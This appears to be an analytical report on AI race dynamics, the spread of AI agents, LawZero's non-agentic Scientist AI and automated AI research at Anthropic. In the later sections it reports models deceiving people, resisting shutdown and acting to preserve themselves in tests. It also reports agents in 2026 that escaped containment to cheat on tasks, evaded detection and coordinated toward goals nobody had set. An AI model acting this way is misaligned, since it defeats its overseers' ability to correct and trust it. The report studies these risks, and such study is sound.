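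If self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, the damage from two processes does not add up. Each player bears *r* whether one process is running or two. At *r* = 3/2, if the rival abstains, a player gets 0 by abstaining and −1/2 by starting. If the rival starts, the player gets −3/2 by abstaining and −1/2 by starting. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does. Both abstaining and both starting are equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing their choice alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

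Conitzer prefers a story about two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light them if they lived there alone. If one tenant lights candles anyway, the other's candles won't change whether the house burns down, so the other might as well enjoy some too. He thinks people would only drift into this situation. Perhaps both tenants used to light tiny, harmless candles and kept the habit when the shops had only large ones. Developers who raced through several less dangerous generations of AI may likewise expect everyone to race through the next.

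Whether competitors will keep a promise to abstain depends heavily on which game they are in. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by breaking the promise, so it is worth little without enforcement. In a Stag Hunt, each player wants to keep the promise as long as the other does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." If he meant it, he sees the AI race as a Stag Hunt, but that answer is easy to give when nobody expects every competitor to pause.

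### When the risk is partly shared

Conitzer suspects that the truth lies somewhere between damage that adds up and damage that doesn't, but he doesn't work out that case. The extension that follows is this report's own. Let *c* be the overlap between the two risks, from 0 when they add up to 1 when they are wholly shared. If both players start, each bears (2 − *c*)*r* and gets

1 − (2 − *c*)*r*.

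The other payoffs stay the same. If the rival abstains, a player does better by starting when 1 − *r* > 0, which means *r* < 1. If the rival starts, a player does better by also starting when 1 − (2 − *c*)*r* > −*r*, which means *r* < 1/(1 − *c*). Both players would prefer that neither started when *r* > 1/(2 − *c*). These conditions divide the values of *r* into four ranges.

| Value of *r* | With *c* = 1/2 | Result |
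|---|---|---|
| Below 1/(2 − *c*) | Below 2/3 | Both start and both gain |
| From 1/(2 − *c*) to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| From 1 to 1/(1 − *c*) | 1 to 2 | Two equilibria |
| Above 1/(1 − *c*) | Above 2 | Abstaining is always better |

When *c* = 1/2 and *r* = 3/4, each player gets −1/8 if both start, which is worse than the 0 each gets if both abstain. Starting is still better than abstaining, whatever the rival does. When *r* rises to 3/2, a player whose rival starts gets −5/4 by starting and −3/2 by abstaining. A player whose rival abstains gets −1/2 by starting and 0 by abstaining. Both starting and both abstaining are therefore equilibria.

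The more the developers' risks overlap, the smaller the range in which they face a Prisoner's Dilemma and the larger the range in which there are two equilibria. The risks of self-improvement probably overlap considerably, because rival developers use similar methods, and a flaw that ruins one company's process is likely to be in the other's too. This is fairly good news for anyone who wants restraint, because when the process is dangerous enough, restraint depends more on developers trusting each other to hold back than on punishing those who don't.

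How much confidence depends on *r*. If the risk is wholly shared and the rival abstains with probability *q*, starting yields 1 − *r* and abstaining yields −(1 − *q*)*r*, so abstaining is better when

*q* > 1/*r*.

A player needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the rival will hold back when *r* = 3/2, but only more than one-tenth sure when *r* = 10. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result with a different model, in which the winner gains a large advantage and the prospect of coming second makes waiting worthless. Players in that model race however large the catastrophe is. Players in Conitzer's shared-risk game also race regardless of its size when each is certain that the other will start, because *r* then cancels out of the comparison. If they have any real doubt that the other will start, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

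In Conitzer's model, an abstainer also loses no customers to a rival who starts. Suppose instead that it loses an extra *k*, which it could have kept by starting as well. The upper limit of the range with two equilibria then rises from 1/(1 − *c*) to (1 + *k*)/(1 − *c*), or from 2 to 4 when *c* = 1/2 and *k* = 1. Losing business this way gives nobody a reason to begin a race when *r* is above 1, but it makes a race that has begun much harder to leave.

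### How many rivals, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so when *e* = 1 a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

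Take first the case where teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

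or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With *µ* = *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety of 1/2 and five choose 1/5.

If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins and takes only as much risk as it needs to keep the runner-up from competing. Its safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to 1, so a team with a narrow lead takes almost no precautions. The following chances of disaster come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with *µ* = 1.

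| | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1/2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1/2 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals make disaster more likely throughout the table, except when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

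That last result would be a poor guide to policy because each team in the model decides only once and, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, cannot respond when a rival slows down. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that keep developing until they choose to stop for good, and each can see the other stop. Observation helps here because a company that stops at a dangerous enough point knows that its rival will see this and stop too. When news of a stop travels slowly, each company would rather stop second, and if it travels slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. So although information about capabilities can be harmful when it reveals that a rival is close behind, information that a rival has stopped can make it safe to stop too.

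In the best case in *Racing to Ruin*, the two companies are certain to stop by the time the disaster rate matches the proportional gain in profit from going on alone, but they may not stop sooner. If another year of development would raise a company's profits by 10%, they might continue until the chance of disaster was around 10% a year. In weighing that risk, each company counts only the profits it would lose itself. If each thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

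### Beliefs, leads, small steps and states

Conitzer's two players agree about *r*, but real developers don't. Suppose one company puts the risk at 1/4 and the other puts it at 3/2, with *c* = 1/2. The optimist starts whatever the other company does. The pessimist would have abstained alongside another pessimist, but now expects −3/2 from abstaining and −5/4 from starting, so it starts too. One optimist is enough to start a race that the pessimist considers a disaster. This makes disagreement over the size of the risk at least as important as the structure of the game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the Prisoner's Dilemma on these grounds, arguing that would-be racers overestimate what they stand to gain and overlook how much their own racing provokes opponents to race. If that is right, many of them would serve their own interests better by abstaining.

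The game also has two equal players who each press a button once, whereas developers move in small steps and one is usually ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading company's capability is ahead of safety. Both companies race when the danger is low. When it is high, they can't sustain a race, so in equilibrium they pace themselves, and if they are tied, they advance no faster than safety does. At levels of danger in between, either outcome is possible. A company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader can get somewhat ahead of safety and then pause until safety or the rival reaches it. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't rule out a race, even when it is very fast.

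These models treat states only as possible players, but states can also change the payoffs. In Conitzer's Prisoner's Dilemma with *r* = 3/4 and damage that adds up, a fine of just over a quarter of what a company gains by starting would make abstaining the better choice for both companies. With *c* = 1/2, the fine would have to exceed 5/8 of that gain to deter a company whose rival has already started, so a government that acts early can use a smaller fine. Whether it acts at all depends partly on rival governments, which face a similar game.

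### When a refusal should last

If competition limits choice, a developer should be able to refuse a feature for a long time when refusing puts it at little disadvantage, either because few customers want the feature or because a rule penalizes every developer that includes it. A leader can also refuse a valuable feature, but only until a rival catches up. A developer without a lead can keep refusing a valuable feature only if its rivals also refuse and it can verify that they do. Joint refusal should be harder to maintain among more companies, since each additional company is another that might be optimistic enough about the feature to build it.

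The competition account, like determinism, predicts that a lone refusal will fail when rivals are close and the advantage is large. But determinists expect joint refusals to collapse once the advantage is plain, while on the competition account they can last as long as the companies can see one another complying. Unlike momentum, the competition account also predicts that a feature nobody has built on yet will be very hard to refuse if a rival is about to release it. The account would be doubtful if companies in the middle of the field gave up valuable features for years without falling behind, even though their rivals made no matching refusal.

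Companies can check a rival's progress on agency much more easily than its progress on self-improvement. Anyone can buy a competitor's agent on the day it is released and see what it does, but self-improvement happens inside a company, on models that outsiders may not see for months. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay between building a capability and revealing it lets a company that breaks ranks gain a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Developers might therefore find it harder to hold one another back on self-improvement than on agency, even though far fewer customers are asking for self-improvement.

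## How agency entered AI systems

Years before anyone sold an AI agent, people argued about whether advanced AI needed agency. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for assuming that it did. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument that a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who decides whether to follow it.

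On this account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool displays the answer while the agent carries it out. Programmers can choose either last step, so Karnofsky thought they could build tools and keep most of the benefit of agents. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that this risk called for security measures to stop those developers.

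Early commenters replied that people could use a tool to build an agent, and that autopilots and trading programs already showed a demand for machines that act. Karnofsky's own argument makes the first reply hard to rebut, because if execution is a separate step, a cautious developer can leave it out but someone else can add it later.

### Whether agents outcompete tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that tool AIs would lose to agent AIs even if developers could build both. The argument has four premises: buyers want things done, human involvement slows the work, human checking adds less as AI improves, and agency makes AI more intelligent.

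Buyers often want results more than advice. In Branwen's examples, an investor wants money rather than good stock tips, and a traveller wants to arrive rather than to know the way. But people sometimes want to make the decision themselves. A patient choosing between two treatments may want excellent advice but not want a machine to choose.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the second premise with cleaning. A cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with no workers at all. Branwen makes the same point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one slow step limits a whole process. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

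1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/*h*. A trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can never become more than twice as fast. If the overseer accounts for only 5%, it can become almost twenty times as fast. The cleaning example makes the gap look as large as possible because the person in it does the work. Barnett and colleagues leave out the arrangement in which robots clean and one supervisor checks a hundred rooms.

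Branwen's evidence for the third premise comes from "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, people chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. People who rely on a machine also get worse at checking it.

A simple calculation shows when a business would keep the checker. Let *c* be the cost of checking one action, *p* the probability that the action is wrong, *f* the share of errors that the checker catches, and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. Checking pays when

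*c* < *fpL*.

Suppose a check costs $5, the checker catches three-quarters of errors, and an error costs $1,000. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, each check saves $15 on average, so the business keeps checking. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, a check saves only $1.50 and the business stops. This supports Branwen, but *L*, the cost of an error, includes only the business's own losses, so liability for harm to others can make checking worthwhile again.

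Branwen's fourth and most ambitious premise is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. He adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This is true of what each could achieve, but a buyer also has to trust the agent to refrain. Choosing training examples is also much safer than sending emails or spending money, and a developer could allow the first without the others. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting in the world.

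### Services, and three reasons to expect agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) offered the main alternative to Branwen's forecast. He pointed out that people value AI for services such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. Many specialised systems could together provide these services, including developing new services, without any single AI that pursues open-ended goals and modifies itself. He concluded that there was surprisingly little practical reason to build such an AI.

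His scheme included agents with limited tasks, such as self-driving cars, and he admitted that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous agents. Today's coding agents therefore don't refute him, since each works on a job that a person has set. But he expected specialised components to handle most tasks, and developers have built general models that can take on almost any task. This makes it easier to extend an agent from one task to the next.

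The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a position between Branwen and Drexler. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked whether people would have incentives to build systems that make and execute plans, using a model of the world that includes how power works. He gave three reasons to expect so:

- **Usefulness:** many valuable tasks, such as running a company or a series of experiments, seem to require planning and acting.
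- **Available techniques:** training a general planner may be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, even if other ways exist. If flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, people who just want tables create an incentive to make flammable ones.
- **By-products:** planning may develop inside a system trained for something else, without its designers expecting or even noticing it.

Carlsmith gave usefulness the most weight, and said it would be a substantial comfort if agents turned out not to be uniquely useful. He also warned that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities AI will need for a task based on how humans do it. But splitting a system into tools doesn't necessarily avoid agency. In his example, four programs together run a company, although none of them has that goal: one proposes business plans, another predicts their earnings, a third checks whether they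 are legal and a fourth assigns the work.

### Where human review is cheap or compulsory

Agents have little advantage in tasks with a slow step that can't be removed. If an AI suggests a new drug and a chemist spends a day reviewing it before several years of clinical trials, removing the chemist would save only one day. Drexler notes that law and institutional rules already require human oversight of much biomedical research, so a system that skipped oversight would be omitting part of the job rather than doing it more efficiently.

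Drexler also distinguished tactical decisions from strategic ones. A missile defence system that waits for a person may respond too late, but a government choosing a ten-year strategy has time to think. An AI that could make an excellent strategic choice could just as well offer several excellent options. He expected senior officials to keep their authority over strategic decisions because they would gain little by giving it up.

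Such restraint seems weaker when it depends on an organisation's own promise, as with military drones. Branwen describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough people to oversee its drones, and how operational pressure led some overseers to approve decisions without real scrutiny. By 2019, after repeated assurances that a human would stay in control, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

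The claim that agents win is therefore strong for fast or repetitive work in which errors have minor consequences, and weak where the law requires a person's judgement or where another step takes most of the time. Programming suits agents unusually well because software can test much of their code automatically. Agents can use the results to correct their work without waiting for anyone, and developers can use them as a convenient reward for training.

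### From browsing to personal agents

The table sorts the main steps by the three routes set out at the start: design, selection and by-product.

| Period | Step | Who decided | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Browsing and tool use | OpenAI, Google and university researchers | Designed |
| 2023 | AutoGPT | An outside programmer | Designed, then selected |
| 2024–25 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | OpenAI, then DeepSeek and others | By-product |
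| 2024–25 | Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks | Frontier developers | Designed |
| 2024–25 | Computer-use and coding agents | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Designed, then selected |
| 2026 | Personal agents | OpenAI and Meta | Designed, then selected |

In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that could search the web, follow links and quote what it found. The researchers wanted more accurate answers to questions. They recognised that live web access carried a risk, but judged GPT-3 far too weak to exploit that access dangerously. In October 2022 researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and taking actions such as searches. On several tasks it performed better than reasoning or acting alone. Both teams deliberately gave models the ability to act, mainly because it improved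 results.

After AutoGPT, the companies developing AI models no longer decided whether their models would be turned into agents. Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, released it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The program prompted GPT-4 to divide a goal into tasks and work through them in a loop. Richards wanted AI that could plan further ahead and correct itself. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops, but more than 100,000 people bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub within about a month.

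Richards's choice made little difference to when such programs appeared. Another outsider, the investor Yohei Nakajima, released a similar program called BabyAGI at almost the same time. OpenAI had more control because both programs relied on its model, and it could have banned them in its terms of use. But OpenAI was also moving toward agents. A week before AutoGPT's release, it had announced that ChatGPT would be able to browse the web and run code.

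These early agents failed mostly because their models were bad at long tasks, and developers then trained models to overcome this weakness. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI wanted a model that was better at mathematics, science and programming, but a model that can notice a mistake and try another approach is also a better agent. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and described its method.

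Developers also trained models directly on multi-step tasks. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train Deep Research, released in February 2025, to search for sources and write reports. It also taught its o3 model, released that April, when to use tools as well as how. These were clearly decisions to increase agency, and they required far more computing power and expertise than AutoGPT did. If the few companies able to do such training had all refused in 2023, capable agents might have arrived years later, though one company's refusal would probably have delayed them by only months.

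In October 2024, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to offer computer use publicly. Its model viewed screenshots, moved the cursor and typed. The company argued that it was better to introduce computer use while models were still weak, so that people could address safety problems before the stakes rose. OpenAI released its own computer-use agent, Operator, three months later and designed it to hand control back to the user for passwords and payment details. Coding agents spread more through selection. Claude Code began as an Anthropic employee's experiment, and the company released it after its own engineers had started using it.

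Personal agents brought the same abilities to the general public. OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, for its more expensive subscriptions in September 2026, and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Fortune reported that month that Dots can browse, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request, through any accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to an October 2026 report by CNA.

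That is fast adoption, although it amounts to under 3% of the two countries' population, and people can set up an account without delegating their errands to the agent. Meta can also advertise Muse to the huge number of people who use its other apps. The figure shows that millions of people are willing to try an agent, but not that they would have rejected one that required approval before each purchase.

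### Goals that nobody specified

While developers were adding agency on purpose, researchers were also finding agency that nobody had intended. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this implicit agency. They review tests in which models with incomplete instructions deceived people, acted to preserve themselves or resisted shutdown. Some models could also tell that researchers were testing them and changed their behaviour.

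They suggest two causes. First, a model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Second, reinforcement learning then rewards answers for their effects, such as winning a person's approval, so a model can learn to produce those effects by flattery or deception. The second cause is hard to avoid when building an agent, because developers train agents by rewarding them for getting things done.

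Many of these tests use artificial situations designed to tempt a model, so they show what models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use. A model that blocks a shutdown may also be trying to finish its task rather than to survive. But events outside such tests have made the findings harder to dismiss. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. These behaviours are by-products, but they caused damage through abilities that developers had added deliberately.

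### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop an alternative to AI agents. Its proposed Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. Bengio and colleagues foresee it helping human scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build more powerful AI safely.

The design starts with the training data. Software would rewrite most texts as records of what someone claimed, with the source and date. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the like would count as facts. A document in which someone says "I must not be shut down" would then be evidence about the person who wrote it, and the system would try to explain the statement instead of adopting its attitude.

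A neural network, the Predictor, would learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true given this evidence. For a harder question, a second component would generate possible explanations or intermediate steps, and the system would average its predictions over them. Training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance, and it is the main difference from how developers train agents. The Predictor would therefore get no signal that flattery earns approval, which a chatbot can learn.

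A guardrail would then use the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer could cause harm. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the predicted probability of harm if the system answers and *p*<sub>0</sub> the probability if it stays silent. The system withholds the answer when

log[*p*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)] − log[*p*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)] > *α*,

where *α* is a limit that people set. Suppose *α* is 0.5. With natural logarithms, an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2% scores about 0.70, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the risk to only 1.2% scores about 0.18 and goes through.

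To get a dangerous answer past this guardrail, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor, because coordinated errors are rare and nothing in the training favours them. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. One mistaken idea about what counts as harm could distort thousands of answers in the same direction, without any hidden goal. The proof does not cover unintentional mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the paper sets requirements for the software that would separate claims from facts but does not supply a finished algorithm.

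A simple wrapper could do the repeated questioning that would turn a Scientist AI into an agent. Let *Q*(*G* | *x*, *a*) be the Predictor's estimate of the probability that goal *G* will come about if someone takes action *a* in situation *x*. A short program could ask for this estimate for each action on a list, carry out the action with the highest estimate, and repeat. Another language model could supply the list. The program would restore the execution step that Karnofsky's tool leaves out.

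Such an agent would pursue the goal its user set, and the Predictor would still have no goal of its own. But most of the familiar dangers of agency would return. If the action most likely to achieve *G* is to prevent a shutdown, the wrapper will choose it. *Tools want to become agents* argues that even when a tool only writes plans, the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out, because the AI is one of its owner's most useful resources. The guardrail could block dangerous actions while it stayed in place, but someone with a full copy of the system could remove it.

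LawZero's 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agent, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current direction of its research. The design would put any agency in separate code that people can inspect, which is an improvement over goals hidden inside a neural network. But an effective guardrail would make companies' agents safer to buy, so LawZero could succeed technically and still increase the number of agents in use.

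### Resources on each side

LawZero began with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources that LawZero said would be essential for training and evaluating the core parts of Scientist AI at scale. In September LawZero announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Its main published result so far is the mathematical safety case, together with proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

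LawZero's new funding is about seven times its launch budget after currency conversion, but it is still small for this industry. Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than four times that amount in a single year on simulated workplaces for training agents. Investors will fund unusual approaches when they expect a profit. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that LeCun, another AI pioneer, raised $1.03 billion for a company less than three months old that is developing a different kind of AI from today's chatbots. LawZero's slow progress is weak evidence that non-agentic AI can't compete, because nobody has yet tried to build it with a frontier developer's budget.

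### How well each account fits

Determinism explains why rivals produced the same thing so quickly. AutoGPT and BabyAGI appeared almost together, DeepSeek followed o1 by four months, Operator followed Anthropic's computer use by three, and both Dots and Muse arrived around September 2026. But intelligence alone did not make models good agents. For several years, models could write essays and computer programs but were poor agents, and developers had to train them specifically for long tasks. A determinist can say that this training was inevitable, but the reason would be demand and competition.

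Social construction better explains the purposes agents were given. OpenAI's researchers gave a model a browser to make its answers more accurate, and others later used similar abilities for shopping and office work. Cyclists similarly rejected the air tyre as a source of comfort, then accepted it as a way to go faster. Operator hands control to the user for passwords and payments, which also shows that developers could choose different limits. It is harder for constructivists to explain why companies with such different businesses, such as Anthropic, which earns much of its money from business customers, and Meta, which earns much of its money from advertising, all decided to offer agents.

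Hughes's theory of technological momentum fits the period after 2024, when training environments, shared tool standards and new working habits made agents more useful and harder to give up. It fits the beginning less well. The theory predicts that a small group can easily refuse a young technology, but by 2023 anyone who could program and pay for access to GPT-4 could build a crude agent, so only the companies that owned the models could have refused effectively.

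Competition explains the copying and the pressure to remove human checks. It also predicts that tools will survive where the law requires a person's judgement. It explains the first moves less well. No rival's product forced OpenAI to build WebGPT in 2021, and Anthropic offered computer use before any other frontier developer. Both companies may have hoped to get ahead, but they had more freedom to wait than the companies that followed them.

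## How self-improvement entered AI development

I. J. Good based his 1965 prediction of an intelligence explosion on a definition quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine must be better at it than people are.

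That much is true by definition, but an explosion also requires that the gains don't shrink too fast from one machine to the next. If each machine is 50% more capable than the one before, the tenth successor is about 58 times as capable as the original. If the gain halves each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, no successor is more than about 2.4 times as capable as the original. Good's definition is consistent with either outcome.

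Good also expected the machine to come before the self-improvement. In practice, companies began handing parts of AI research to models that were much worse than their engineers at most of the job. People decided whether to let a chatbot write a function, and later whether to let an agent fix a bug overnight, but nobody ever had to decide whether to switch on a machine that designs its successors.

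### One handover after another

Anthropic describes its own history in stages. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code and the documents. Then they began asking chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code themselves and passing hours of work to other agents. One employee reported writing no code for about five months.

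Developers handed longer tasks to models as the models became able to do them, and a manager who had already delegated short tasks had little reason not to delegate longer ones. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the same success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached it on tasks of twelve hours.

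Someone could still have said no at several points, though what a refusal would have required changed a good deal along the way.

| What people handed over | When | What saying no would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Writing snippets | From 2023 | Banning staff from using a product the company sold to everyone else |
| Editing and running code | From 2025 | Keeping agents out of the company's own research code |
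| Checking code and directing other agents | By 2026 | Hiring more reviewers, or producing less |
| Choosing the next experiment | Partly, in 2026 | Reserving the choice for people even when the model chooses better |
| Approving a successor | Not yet | Insisting that a person judges each new model and can reject it |

The clearest opportunity to keep self-improvement out of AI development was probably in early 2025, when Anthropic could have sold a coding agent without using it to build its next model. Its engineers would have lost a tool they already liked, though the tool wrote only a small share of the code at the time. The danger was also hard to see, because a bug fix written by a model looks much like one written by a person.

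Amdahl's law implies that refusing to hand a task to AI would have sacrificed more speed later on. Suppose AI research consists of sixty equally long tasks, and AI does any task instantly. Handing over the first task speeds up the research by less than 2%. When people do only ten of the tasks, handing over one more speeds it up by 11%, and when they do only two, handing over one doubles the speed. A company can therefore easily refuse early on, when it seems pointless, but will find it hardest to refuse when that would slow research substantially. Real tasks differ in length, and AI takes time and computing power, so these figures exaggerate the gains from the last steps, but the gains should still grow as people do fewer tasks.

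Once Claude produced code faster than people could read it, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the company's code. Anthropic tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, which is a good reason to use it. Hughes would call this correcting a reverse salient, but it also means there is one less point at which a person has to check the code.

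### Anthropic's internal figures

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its merged code that Claude writes, which had passed 80% by May 2026. If anything, this is an underestimate, because some of the lines not attributed to Claude were generated automatically by ordinary software. But the figure measures who typed the code, and it could be this high even if people still made nearly all the decisions.

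The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the gain in research could be far smaller. If half of an engineer's time used to go to work other than coding, and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, the engineer could finish at most twice as many projects even if coding took no time. Eight times as much code would then mean at least four times as much code per project, much of which nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

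Staff estimates fall between these. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Such polls deserve caution. METR had objected to an earlier Anthropic survey because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up.

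Tests with a fixed goal show the steepest rise. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how wasteful the starting code was, so these results don't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more reliable because they were all given the same task.

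A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when a person had taken a detour. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. It preferred the choice of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and that of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. In a footnote, the company reports that at 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

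The footnote matters as much as the headline. Let *g* be the share of moments at which the researcher is about to go astray. If a model took over every choice, it would improve on the person in a share

0.64*g* + 0.20(1 − *g*)

of cases, which exceeds one half only when *g* is above about 68%. Few researchers who were wrong that often would keep their jobs. So the results don't support letting the model decide, although they support asking for its opinion, since the person can ignore a bad suggestion. What they do suggest is fairly quick improvement on the hard cases.

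In the company's most ambitious experiment, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran tests and shared results. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

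All of these figures come from a company that sells the model. It has an interest in impressive numbers, but it also published several unflattering ones.

### An outside estimate with the evidence removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the closest thing to an audit. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on it for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of the models but no payment.

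METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

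Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled, that guess implies that it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI help.

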